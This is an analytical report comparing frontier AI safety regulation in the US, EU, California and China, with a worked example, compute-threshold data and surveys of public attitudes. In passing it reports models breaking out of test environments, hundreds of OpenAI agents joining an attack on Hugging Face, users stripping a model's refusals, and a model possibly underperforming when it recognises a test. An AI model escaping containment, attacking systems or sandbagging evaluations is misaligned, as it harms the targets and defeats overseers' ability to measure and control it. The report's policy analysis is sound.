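On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST, authorised $100 million a year for it, and put it in charge of transparency rules and outside audits. The draft would also have blocked for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

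A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The White House was also critical, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes it as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. The least contentious part moved first, in a separate Obernolte bill to put CAISI into law. The House science committee advanced that bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

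On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill devoted to catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and divides their developers into three tiers. Duties accumulate from one tier to the next, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

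| Tier | Money over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report before or when deploying a model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass through a yearly outside audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
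| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Give a licensed outside verifier access at any time |

Because the bill's tiers depend partly on spending, it would cover some companies that are exempt from the main duties of California's SB 53. A laboratory that has spent $4 billion on AI in three years and earned $300 million would need a framework and an audit under the bill. SB 53 would require neither, because the laboratory's revenue is below $500 million a year.

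The definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in California's SB 53 but adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the listed dangers. This would cover many human-supervised cyberattacks that SB 53 seems to miss.

The incident rules differ more. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make theft of the weights and loss of control reportable whether or not they injure anyone. OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, which California officials decided was below their threshold, would therefore have had a good chance of being reportable if the models involved were large enough. The bill does not define loss of control. Taken literally, the term might include quite minor failures, so the Commerce Department would have to decide which failures count.

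Verifiers would check whether a very large developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $300 billion in benefits and sees a 5% chance of a catastrophe costing $2 trillion. The expected loss is

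0.05 × $2 trillion = $100 billion,

so on a simple reading the model passes, with a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. A verifier could give catastrophes extra weight, but the definition does not require it. It also leaves open what to do when the benefits go mainly to the company's customers and the risk falls on everybody.

Another weakness is that officials can raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. As algorithms improve, developers may be able to train dangerous models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

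The penalties are much heavier than California's. A violation can cost up to $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $1 million in total for a violation under SB 53. But companies would have at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, so even a law passed in December 2026 would not require any before December 2027.

The bill would also replace the power improvised in June with a defined one. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could get a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

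This would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would prevent some repeats of the Anthropic episode, but perhaps not all, because officials could justify an export directive as a measure against China without mentioning catastrophic risk.

In exchange, states could no longer impose their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and help enforce the Act. Generally applicable state laws would still apply, so California could probably still bring a case like its suit against OpenAI.

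### Three other proposals

On the day Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, two other House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. The bill came days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). SB 1047 had contained a similar shutdown requirement.

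The hack also influenced the FRONTIER Act. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models and hold a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The Senate talks involve more powerful people, including the majority leader, John Thune, the commerce committee chair, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and that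 Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

Senators were negotiating amid growing alarm, which Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, connects with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements. The company had opposed SB 1047 in 2024.

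In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition ranging from AI safety groups to Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate on 16 September for standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The last demand conflicts with both the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft. The coalition fears that Congress will replace strong state laws with a weak federal one. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors can answer that their bill is stronger than SB 53 on almost every point, but states would lose the ability to respond if Congress failed to update it.

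A third group of House members sides with the coalition on this. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November, after the midterm elections. The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

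| Proposal | Power to stop a model | State laws on catastrophic risk | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Largely overridden | Introduced and sent to two committees on 23 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Not its main subject | Introduced in July |
| Senate draft | Government could block a release | Overridden | In negotiation, with no public text by mid-September |
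| SAFE AI Act | Emergency authority | States may go further | Outline of 19 November, with bill text to follow |

None of these proposals has become law, and when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, all unfinished bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to start again. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Semafor reported in September that only the Senate draft had a chance of passing before 2027. According to Beyer's statement of 19 November, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text, which suggests that they are planning for a longer effort.

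All four proposals have bipartisan support and include some way to stop a dangerous model. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill with milder powers. Public attitudes to risk can hardly have changed enough in two years to explain the shift, but the models and the incidents involving them changed a great deal.

### Trump's statements and the new task force

Any bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and his position has been hard to predict. On 14 September, as the Senate talks became public, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October, he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, the Washington Examiner reported.

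In early November, Trump told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the bad elements of AI needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

These statements are more consistent than they look. Trump seems to accept that AI is dangerous in some ways, wants the government to know about the dangers, and rejects any duty that might slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. The June order and a task force under an intelligence chief both fit this position. The power to block releases proposed in the Senate does not fit it, unless the sponsors can persuade him that it would rarely be used on American companies. The export directive badly hurt an American company, but the administration was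 reportedly concerned about Chinese access.

### The harms that federal action names

The federal measures differ sharply in the catastrophic harms they cover.

| Measure | Cyberattacks | CBRN weapons | Loss of control | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding duty to report, revoked in January 2025 |
| June 2026 order, model review | Yes | No | No | Voluntary |
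| June 2026 export directive | Probably the main concern | Not in the reported reasons | Not in the reported reasons | Binding on one company for 18 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | None unless enacted |

The Trump administration's 2026 measures mostly address hacking. CAISI's voluntary work still covers biological and nuclear threats, as do the Senate talks, where Cruz names them as the reason for legislating. The executive branch has given loss of control the least attention, even though the year's best-known incidents involved models that broke out of their test environments.

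A developer would therefore have no general federal duty to test, before releasing a model, whether it is very good at designing pathogens, or to tell anyone if it found that it was. California's law might impose such duties, but the administration wants to override it.

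## The regimes side by side

None of the governments compared here requires developers to prove, before releasing a model, that it will not help cause a catastrophe. Each has built part of a system that would require this proof. The table shows the regimes as of December 2026.

| Case | Harms named | Binding? | Trigger | Before release | Internal use | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: filing rules | Political content, discrimination, privacy and other consumer harm | Yes | Public service that could sway opinion | Run the required tests and file with the CAC | Exempt | Correction orders, suspension of the service |
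| China: AI Safety Governance Framework | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and many others | No | None | Nothing compulsory | Advice only | No penalty |
| China: 2026 agent and export rules | Agent failures, malicious code, loss of technology | Export registration yes, agent guidelines probably not | Exporting a listed technology | Register the export, which seems to include publishing weights | Only if the technology goes abroad | Presumably general trade law for exports |
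| EU: AI Act | CBRN, hacking, loss of control, manipulation, harm to rights | Yes | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Evaluate the model and reduce its risks | Only for models meant for the market | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, recall |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | CBRN, autonomous attacks, evading control | Yes | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, plus $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Covered | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
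| US federal government | Mostly hacking | No, apart from export orders | Score on a classified benchmark | Nothing compulsory | No general duty | None, unless a company breaks an export order |

Officials in all three places have named weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as dangers in government documents, so ignorance does not explain the gaps. Zhang and colleagues see a global convergence on frontier safety policies. That fairly describes the vocabulary, and European and Californian law since 2025, but Chinese and US federal law still do not require such a policy.

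China's internet regulator, the CAC, can keep a chatbot off the market until its provider has filed it, but the tests providers must run don't cover whether the chatbot would help with weapons. Large developers in Europe and California must address that danger, but they can release a model without official approval.

All the regimes leave most of the testing to the developer. The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself if it doubts the developer's results, but its staff is too small to do this often.

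### One dangerous model under every regime

Suppose a company trains a language model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In trials, novices using the model get much further towards growing and spreading a dangerous pathogen than novices using a search engine. The company, which earned more than $500 million last year, publishes the weights worldwide and runs no chatbot of its own.

In the table, the developer is Chinese in the China column and Californian in the two American columns. EU law applies to both, because Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). Publishing weights that Europeans can download probably counts as placing a model on that market.

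| Step | China | EU | California | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passes the compute threshold | No duty | Notify the Commission | No notice required | No duty |
| Testing for help with pathogens | Ethics review, but no such test | Required | Required only if the company's own framework promises it | Voluntary |
| Publishing the weights | Register the export | Assess and reduce the risk first | Publish a summary of the risk assessment | No duty, unless officials issue an export order |
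| An attack with the model kills 100 people | Guidance only | Report, within 10 days under the Code | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if more lives are in imminent danger | No duty |

EU law applies first. If the training run lasts 90 days at a constant speed, it passes 10²⁵ FLOP on day 3 and 10²⁶ on day 30. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of day 3, or earlier if it knew in advance that the model would pass the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission could therefore start asking questions months before release.

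Open weights are close to impossible to recall once published. A company that follows the Code normally sends its report on the model by the launch date, and thousands of people may have copies by the time an official has read it. The company's own decision about whether to release the weights therefore matters more than the official's review. Users can remove a model's refusal to discuss pathogens, so an honest assessment would have to treat the published model as if it had no such safeguard. The company would then withhold the weights under most sensible limits on risk, but it sets the limit itself.

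In California the company could publish the weights on the day it discloses the danger. It would break the law only if its framework had ruled out such a release, it had skipped a promised test, or it misled the public. The penalty for one violation is at most $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of training the model.

The Chinese developer would have to register with the commerce ministry, because the draft export catalogue lists models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The registration form has no questions about weapons. If another company later used the weights to build a public chatbot in China, it would have to file the chatbot with regulators, but the chatbot could pass every required test and still help with the pathogen.

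US officials could try to stop publication with an export directive like the one they sent Anthropic in June. But they would have to learn about the danger first, and federal law does not require the company to tell them. The classified benchmark would not help, because it measures hacking.

If the company instead keeps the weights and uses the model only for its own research, its duties under EU law probably disappear, because it no longer places the model on the market. China's filing and export rules do not apply either, so only the ethics review remains there, and US federal law still requires nothing.

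California's SB 53 still applies. The company's framework must cover internal use, and the company must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, usually every three months. SB 53 does not let the state stop the company from using the model. The summary would not be compulsory if the company had earned $400 million last year instead of more than $500 million.

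The EU therefore has the strictest rules for a released model but probably none for the same model if it is kept in-house. A company that discovers a dangerous capability can avoid most of the law by not releasing the model. That is the right incentive for preventing misuse by the public, but it doesn't address theft of the weights, a malicious employee or loss of control.

### How many models the compute thresholds cover

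The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers far more models than California's 10²⁶. Epoch AI's data through mid-2025 include 33 publicly known models at or above the EU threshold. They divide by the developer's home country as follows.

| Home of developer | At or above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 2 |
| China | 4 | 0 |
| European Union | 2 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 0 |

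The Chinese models are ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and two versions of Zhipu's GLM-4. Both European models come from Mistral. With a threshold of 10²⁶, the EU would have exempted every Chinese and European model on the list.

Only Grok-3 is clearly above the higher threshold. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶, but Epoch AI calls it speculative and thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵. When developers publish too little, the researchers infer compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when they tested it on models with known compute. They also found 22 other models that may exceed 10²⁵. Developers know their own figures, so this uncertainty mainly affects outsiders trying to check who is covered.

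The current numbers are certainly higher. Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is the largest known to Epoch AI and brings the number of American models above 10²⁶ FLOP to at least three. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, or 10 and 80 in its two alternative scenarios, but does not break the projection down by country.

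Most of these models are probably American, with some Chinese and few or no European ones. Using Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all estimated compute for training frontier models. Europe has a larger share of smaller models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts 45 large-scale models from the EU, but that category starts at only 10²³ FLOP.

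Fixed thresholds also age quickly. Epoch AI's median projection assumes that the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the frontier moves ten times further from any fixed threshold in about 18 months:

ln 10 ÷ ln 4.6 ≈ 1.5 years.

The projection puts 235 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, most of them well behind the best. A small, efficient model may be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. The EU can designate such a model, but only once someone has noticed it. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or ability to use tools can be decisive.

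### Datasets of AI rules and safety policies

Counting laws by subject may not show whether states neglect catastrophic risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* sorts more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents in the AGORA archive as of 23 March 2026. A language model scores each document from 1 to 3 on how fully it covers each of 24 kinds of risk. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which uses the results, good coverage requires clear and specific references with at least several sentences of description.

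The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the five risks documents cover most often are security vulnerabilities, governance failures, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The five they cover least often are AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, economic and cultural devaluation, concentration of power, and environmental harm. Weapons and loss of control are on neither list. The neglect of interacting systems looks unfortunate because about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face over the summer.

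This dataset cannot settle a comparison between countries. Most of its documents are American, federal and in English, and many are proposals that never became law. AGORA typically leaves out general laws that also affect AI, such as those California invoked in its suit against OpenAI. The classifier tends to find coverage where a document only uses governance language. Its designers chose it after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

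Legal force is a better measure than the number of documents. The essay *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scores 21 laws, company policies and declarations on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score is 0.64. When the risks are grouped into eight areas, only 2% of the scores are 3, and nearly all of those are for the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms.

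Alignment and control has the highest average of the eight areas, at 1.04, compared with 0.62 for risks to information. This is only limited evidence that governments care about more than content, because one person did the scoring and chose the texts partly for their relevance to frontier AI, and because company policies raise the average. Anthropic's policy scores 2.3 on alignment and control, against 1.3 for the AI Act. But Anthropic dropped a central commitment from its policy in February, so the AI Act may well provide more dependable protection despite its lower score.

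*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looks outside the United States and China and records the strongest instrument each jurisdiction has in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. Only the EU has binding general AI law in all four. Japan and Kenya address all four without any binding law. The paper compares what the texts require, which may differ a good deal from what regulators enforce.

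Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh look at capacity instead, using public information up to 31 August 2026. They judge that only five of their 24 countries have relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling deployment. Their judgements are about readiness and don't show whether a country has ever held back a dangerous model.

Only a small share of American states' AI laws address catastrophic risk. SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California passed in 2025, and only a few states, including New York and Illinois, have comparable laws. But several of the leading developers are based in California, so one law there can matter more than ten elsewhere. The number of laws on a subject is therefore a better measure of legislators' attention than of how much danger the law addresses.

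The evidence on developers is thinner and consists mainly of counts of what they publish. None of the three Chinese companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit had published one by December 2025, and neither had five of the 17 other signatories. Zhang and colleagues also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Siddiqui and co-authors separately reviewed more than 40 policy documents and found that American laboratories define and test for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese ones acknowledge the practice but have not adopted it systematically.

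The direction is consistent, but three companies are a tiny sample, and a company that publishes no test results may still have run tests. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly ran evaluations that it did not publish. Part of any gap today will also be due to the law, since large Californian developers have had to publish frameworks since January 2026.

### Adding dangerous-capability tests to China's filing system

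Zhang and colleagues argue that China could close much of this gap with procedures it already has. Chinese emergency law divides disaster management into four phases: preparation, early warning, response, and recovery. A frontier safety policy serves the first two. A developer prepares for an emergency by setting thresholds and planning safeguards, and regular tests show when a threshold is near, much as seismic monitoring gives warning of an earthquake.

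The filing procedure already requires companies to keep documents about their training data, annotation and monitoring, and then test the model. The researchers would add a frontier safety policy to the documents, with several thresholds above the model's current abilities and a safeguard planned for each. They would also add tests for catastrophic risk, and suggest using Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier evaluations. Developers could set their own thresholds, as in California, or regulators could prescribe safeguards for each level of risk.

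In its February 2024 requirements, TC260 told providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks", and mentioned self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. But the national standard that replaced the document in 2025 does not mention CBRN weapons or loss of control, so the committee did not turn its warning into a test when it had the opportunity.

The filing system was designed for content, and its present tests count bad answers, which does not measure capability. The proposal would add different tests. Assessors would need a version of the model trained to answer, to get past the refusals it learned in training, and a rule that one seriously dangerous result triggers safeguards however well the model does on average. These changes would answer most of the objection that such a system cannot measure capability, though a model that recognises a test could still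 perform below its ability.

Open weights are a harder problem. Filing applies to public services, so the company in the worked example, which publishes weights and runs no chatbot, would never face the new tests. Many Chinese developers also run chatbots and would eventually have to file, but they could publish the weights first, and a failed test would achieve little after that.

The proposal therefore needs another trigger, and Chinese officials have already described one. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold, and requiring protection from research and development onwards. Such a rule could cover both open weights and internal use. Using the commerce ministry's new registration duty would be quicker, since officials could ask for test results before a company publishes a listed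 model, but it would be narrower and would miss models that stay in-house.

The last objection is that too few people can run such tests. Checking 1,000 answers for prohibited content takes patient reviewers and a rulebook, while finding out whether a model helps a novice grow a pathogen takes biologists, secure facilities and probably months. Fewer than 40% of the countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed have relatively stable capacity for red-teaming and safety audits, so the shortage is not unique to China.

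But China would not need to test every service this way. Companies completed 497 new filings in the first ten months of 2026, while Epoch AI lists only four Chinese models above 10²⁵ FLOP up to mid-2025. Even if there are now several times as many, a requirement limited to the most capable models would involve perhaps a few dozen assessments. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology already have relevant experience. Given the shortage, China should start with the largest developers and with cheaper tests of knowledge and hacking rather than wait.

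Zhang and colleagues concede that safety policies work only against dangers people can foresee and measure, and that companies auditing themselves may underreport. Chinese regulators could reduce the second problem by having an outside laboratory repeat the most important tests. In early 2026, regulators moved fast against OpenClaw, an open-source agent that could delete users' emails and other data, by restricting its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. They only had to tell state bodies to stop using a product, whereas requiring DeepSeek or Alibaba to delay a flagship model over a biology test would hold back a model the country wants.

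## Whether attitudes to risk explain the difference

In 1999 Pascal Lamy, then the EU's trade commissioner, said that Americans allow a product if nobody has proved it risky, while Europeans withhold permission if there is a chance of risk. Wiener (2014) quotes this along with similar remarks from the American and British press. If the contrast were accurate, it would help explain why the EU makes AI developers reduce catastrophic risks and the US federal government does not. It would not explain China, which regulates chatbots' answers in detail but does not require tests of whether the chatbots would help someone make a weapon. A cultural explanation of all three has to account for which dangers a society notices as well as how cautious it is.

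### How a society selects its dangers

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky offered such an explanation in *Risk and Culture* (1982). No society can attend to every danger, so people choose among them, and they tend to choose dangers that let them blame conduct they already disapprove of. The Lele of central Africa, for example, suffered from many serious diseases but worried mainly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis, which they traced to particular kinds of wrongdoing. Douglas and Wildavsky accepted that the dangers were real but argued that social life determines which real dangers get attention.

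They expected people in hierarchies to fear disorder and disobedience, and people who live by market competition to fear whatever threatens trade and prosperity. They expected members of small voluntary groups with little internal authority to fear hidden, irreversible disasters caused by large institutions, partly because such a threat holds the group together.

The theory fits AI fairly well. The Chinese party-state ranks subversion as the top risk, the Trump administration worries about falling behind China, and advocacy groups campaigned for California's law on catastrophic AI risk. But these are differences between kinds of organisation, and every large country contains every kind. The theory is also very flexible. If China required developers next year to test whether their models help people make biological weapons, a hierarchy's fear of disorder would explain that just as well.

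Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, uses the term "civic epistemologies" for the habits by which countries decide whether technical claims are true. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Jasanoff compared biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain and Germany. Americans tended to settle disputes in the open, with numbers, rival experts and lawsuits. The British relied more on experts with a record of public service and on evidence that people could see for themselves. Germans preferred committees where representatives of recognised institutions negotiated a shared view.

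AI policy has some of the same features. California makes companies publish their safety frameworks and has taken OpenAI to court. Britain set up a public institute that tests models, and the EU had independent experts draft its code of practice. These resemblances concern how officials establish that a model is dangerous and what they accept as proof. They are much weaker evidence of whether a country will require anyone to check whether models can help with weapons.

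### Europe and America trade places

The United States and Europe have swapped places in how strictly they regulate, which should not happen if national character determines strictness. In *The politics of precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel compares health, safety and environmental rules over five decades. He found that the United States generally had the stricter and more innovative rules between 1960 and 1990, and that Europe took the lead after about 1990. The Regulatory Review lists pesticides, car emissions, ozone-depleting chemicals and the approval of new drugs among the areas where the United States was once more cautious.

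The reasons are mostly political. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, American debates on regulation polarised after 1990, while the EU admitted three "green" countries, Sweden, Finland and Austria, in 1995. American agencies also increasingly needed strong scientific proof of harm to impose a rule, while the precautionary principle let European officials act on weaker evidence. An earlier essay by Vogel adds another cause, regulatory failures, and the best-known European case is the mad cow crisis of the 1990s.

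The crisis may well have changed European culture, which then changed the laws. If so, culture would be an intermediate step, and the crisis would still be the main explanation for the laws.

Vogel's cases, such as genetically modified food, are prominent, and people tend to remember cases that fit a stereotype. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues avoided this problem in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005) by choosing risks at random.

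### A hundred risks drawn at random

The researchers searched the literature for lists of risks and collected 11,992 entries from 252 sources. They dropped entries about other regions and merged duplicates, which left 2,878 distinct risks, and then drew a sample of 100. The sample ranges from workplace accidents and toxic chemicals to recreation and terrorism.

For each risk, the researchers compared the rules in force each year from 1970 to 2004. A year scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was stricter, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers could not tell. If one region regulated first, each year therefore counted in its favor until the other caught up. Two researchers scored every risk independently, then agreed on a result and weighted it by their confidence in it.

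The average weighted score was +0.04 and the unweighted score −0.02. Neither differs from zero by more than chance would produce. The individual risks followed quite different paths:

| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
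| Fluctuating or more complex | 12 |

The results offer Vogel only weak support. Between the first and last five years, the unweighted score moved 0.12 towards Europe. A risk that switches from stricter American rules to stricter European ones moves by 2 points, so six such switches in a hundred would be enough:

6 × 2 ÷ 100 = 0.12.

Hammitt and colleagues conclude that there are no simple national styles of regulation. *The Reality of Precaution*, a later book that Hammitt and Wiener edited with two other researchers, reaches a similar conclusion. Fabry and Garbasso (2014) summarise it as finding that neither Europe nor the United States is more cautious overall, and that each is cautious about different risks. Europeans have been stricter about genetically modified crops and hormones in beef, and Americans about tobacco.

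This is good evidence against the idea that Europe is generally cautious, but it is much less useful for studying catastrophe because the researchers gave every risk the same weight. A country that was strict about bicycles and lax about nuclear reactors would get the same score as one that did the reverse. They also scored rules as written and did not check enforcement. For 12 of the 100 risks, they found no information on regulation in either place and recorded a tie. The study did not cover China, and it ended long before anyone regulated frontier AI.

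In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a reason to expect selective precaution everywhere. He argues that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator that delays a risky drug also delays its benefits to patients. People think they are being cautious only because they notice just one of the dangers, usually one that a recent event has made vivid.

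Governments make both kinds of argument about AI. A rule that holds back a model might prevent an attack, but it might also deny defenders a tool for finding software flaws, or let a rival country get ahead. Officials in Beijing and Washington regard falling behind as a danger, so going faster can look to them like the cautious choice. Sunstein proposes a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" that would still give special weight to the worst outcomes.

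### Hope and fear about AI

Surveys can measure attitudes to risk independently of the laws. Ipsos (2026) asked people whether products and services using AI make them nervous and, in a separate question, excited. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports the share of Gen Z who call the dangers of AI "very serious".

| Country | Nervous | Excited | Gen Z: dangers "very serious" |
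|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64% | 33% | 40% |
| Great Britain | 62% | 29% | – |
| Spain | 52% | 47% | 20% |
| France | 49% | 33% | 18% |
| Italy | 45% | 47% | 13% |
| Germany | 41% | 37% | 24% |
| South Korea | 40% | 74% | – |
| China | 40% | 83% | 13% |
| Japan | 31% | 47% | 12% |

Americans are the most worried, although the US has no general federal duty on catastrophic risk. Chinese respondents are about as nervous as Germans, but more than twice as likely to be excited. The Chinese figures for nervousness and excitement add up to 123%, so at least 23% of Chinese respondents said they were both. China's reputation for being relaxed about AI may come more from high hopes than from a lack of fear, though young Chinese people report less alarm than young Germans.

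Survey results depend heavily on the question asked. The Pew Research Center asks people to choose whether they are more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States in early 2025, but none in China. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that the United States and Italy had the highest share, at about half, and South Korea the lowest, at 16%. Italy ranks only in the middle of the Ipsos figures, so small differences between European countries should not carry much weight.

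The Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question about AI over several years. Its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Federal AI policy changed course more than once during those three years of nearly stable attitudes, so public attitudes cannot explain the changes.

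Feeling nervous about AI is also different from wanting the government to act. Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey that asked 14,239 people in seven countries how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and somewhat lower in Germany.

They then showed respondents pairs of imaginary proposals for AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to see which ones swayed people's choices. Across all countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation.

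The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Chinese respondents preferred government rules to rules written by firms, and national rules to international ones. The Chinese public thus seems to want the state in charge of AI without clearly wanting it to put safety ahead of progress, which is fairly close to current Chinese policy. American policy is much further from the preferences American respondents reported.

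Another of their findings may help to explain that distance. Well-educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else, and legislators and senior officials mostly come from this group.

### Fears of catastrophe

People who are nervous about AI could be worried about jobs, fake videos or the end of humanity. Many surveys list mainly everyday harms. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, for example, lists harms such as lost privacy, misinformation and less human contact. Hampson, Samson and Simpson (*Ipsos Global Survey*, October 2025) report from a 16-country survey that 51% of North Americans and 46% of Europeans expect AI to compromise their privacy. Trust in AI fell when the question mentioned "super intelligence", so people distinguish today's tools from something more powerful.

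A June 2026 poll by the research firm Public First covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that job losses, loss of human control and misuse by bad actors were among the most common fears. Many respondents described AI "taking control". Fears of catastrophe are therefore no longer confined to specialists, but the poll did not include China.

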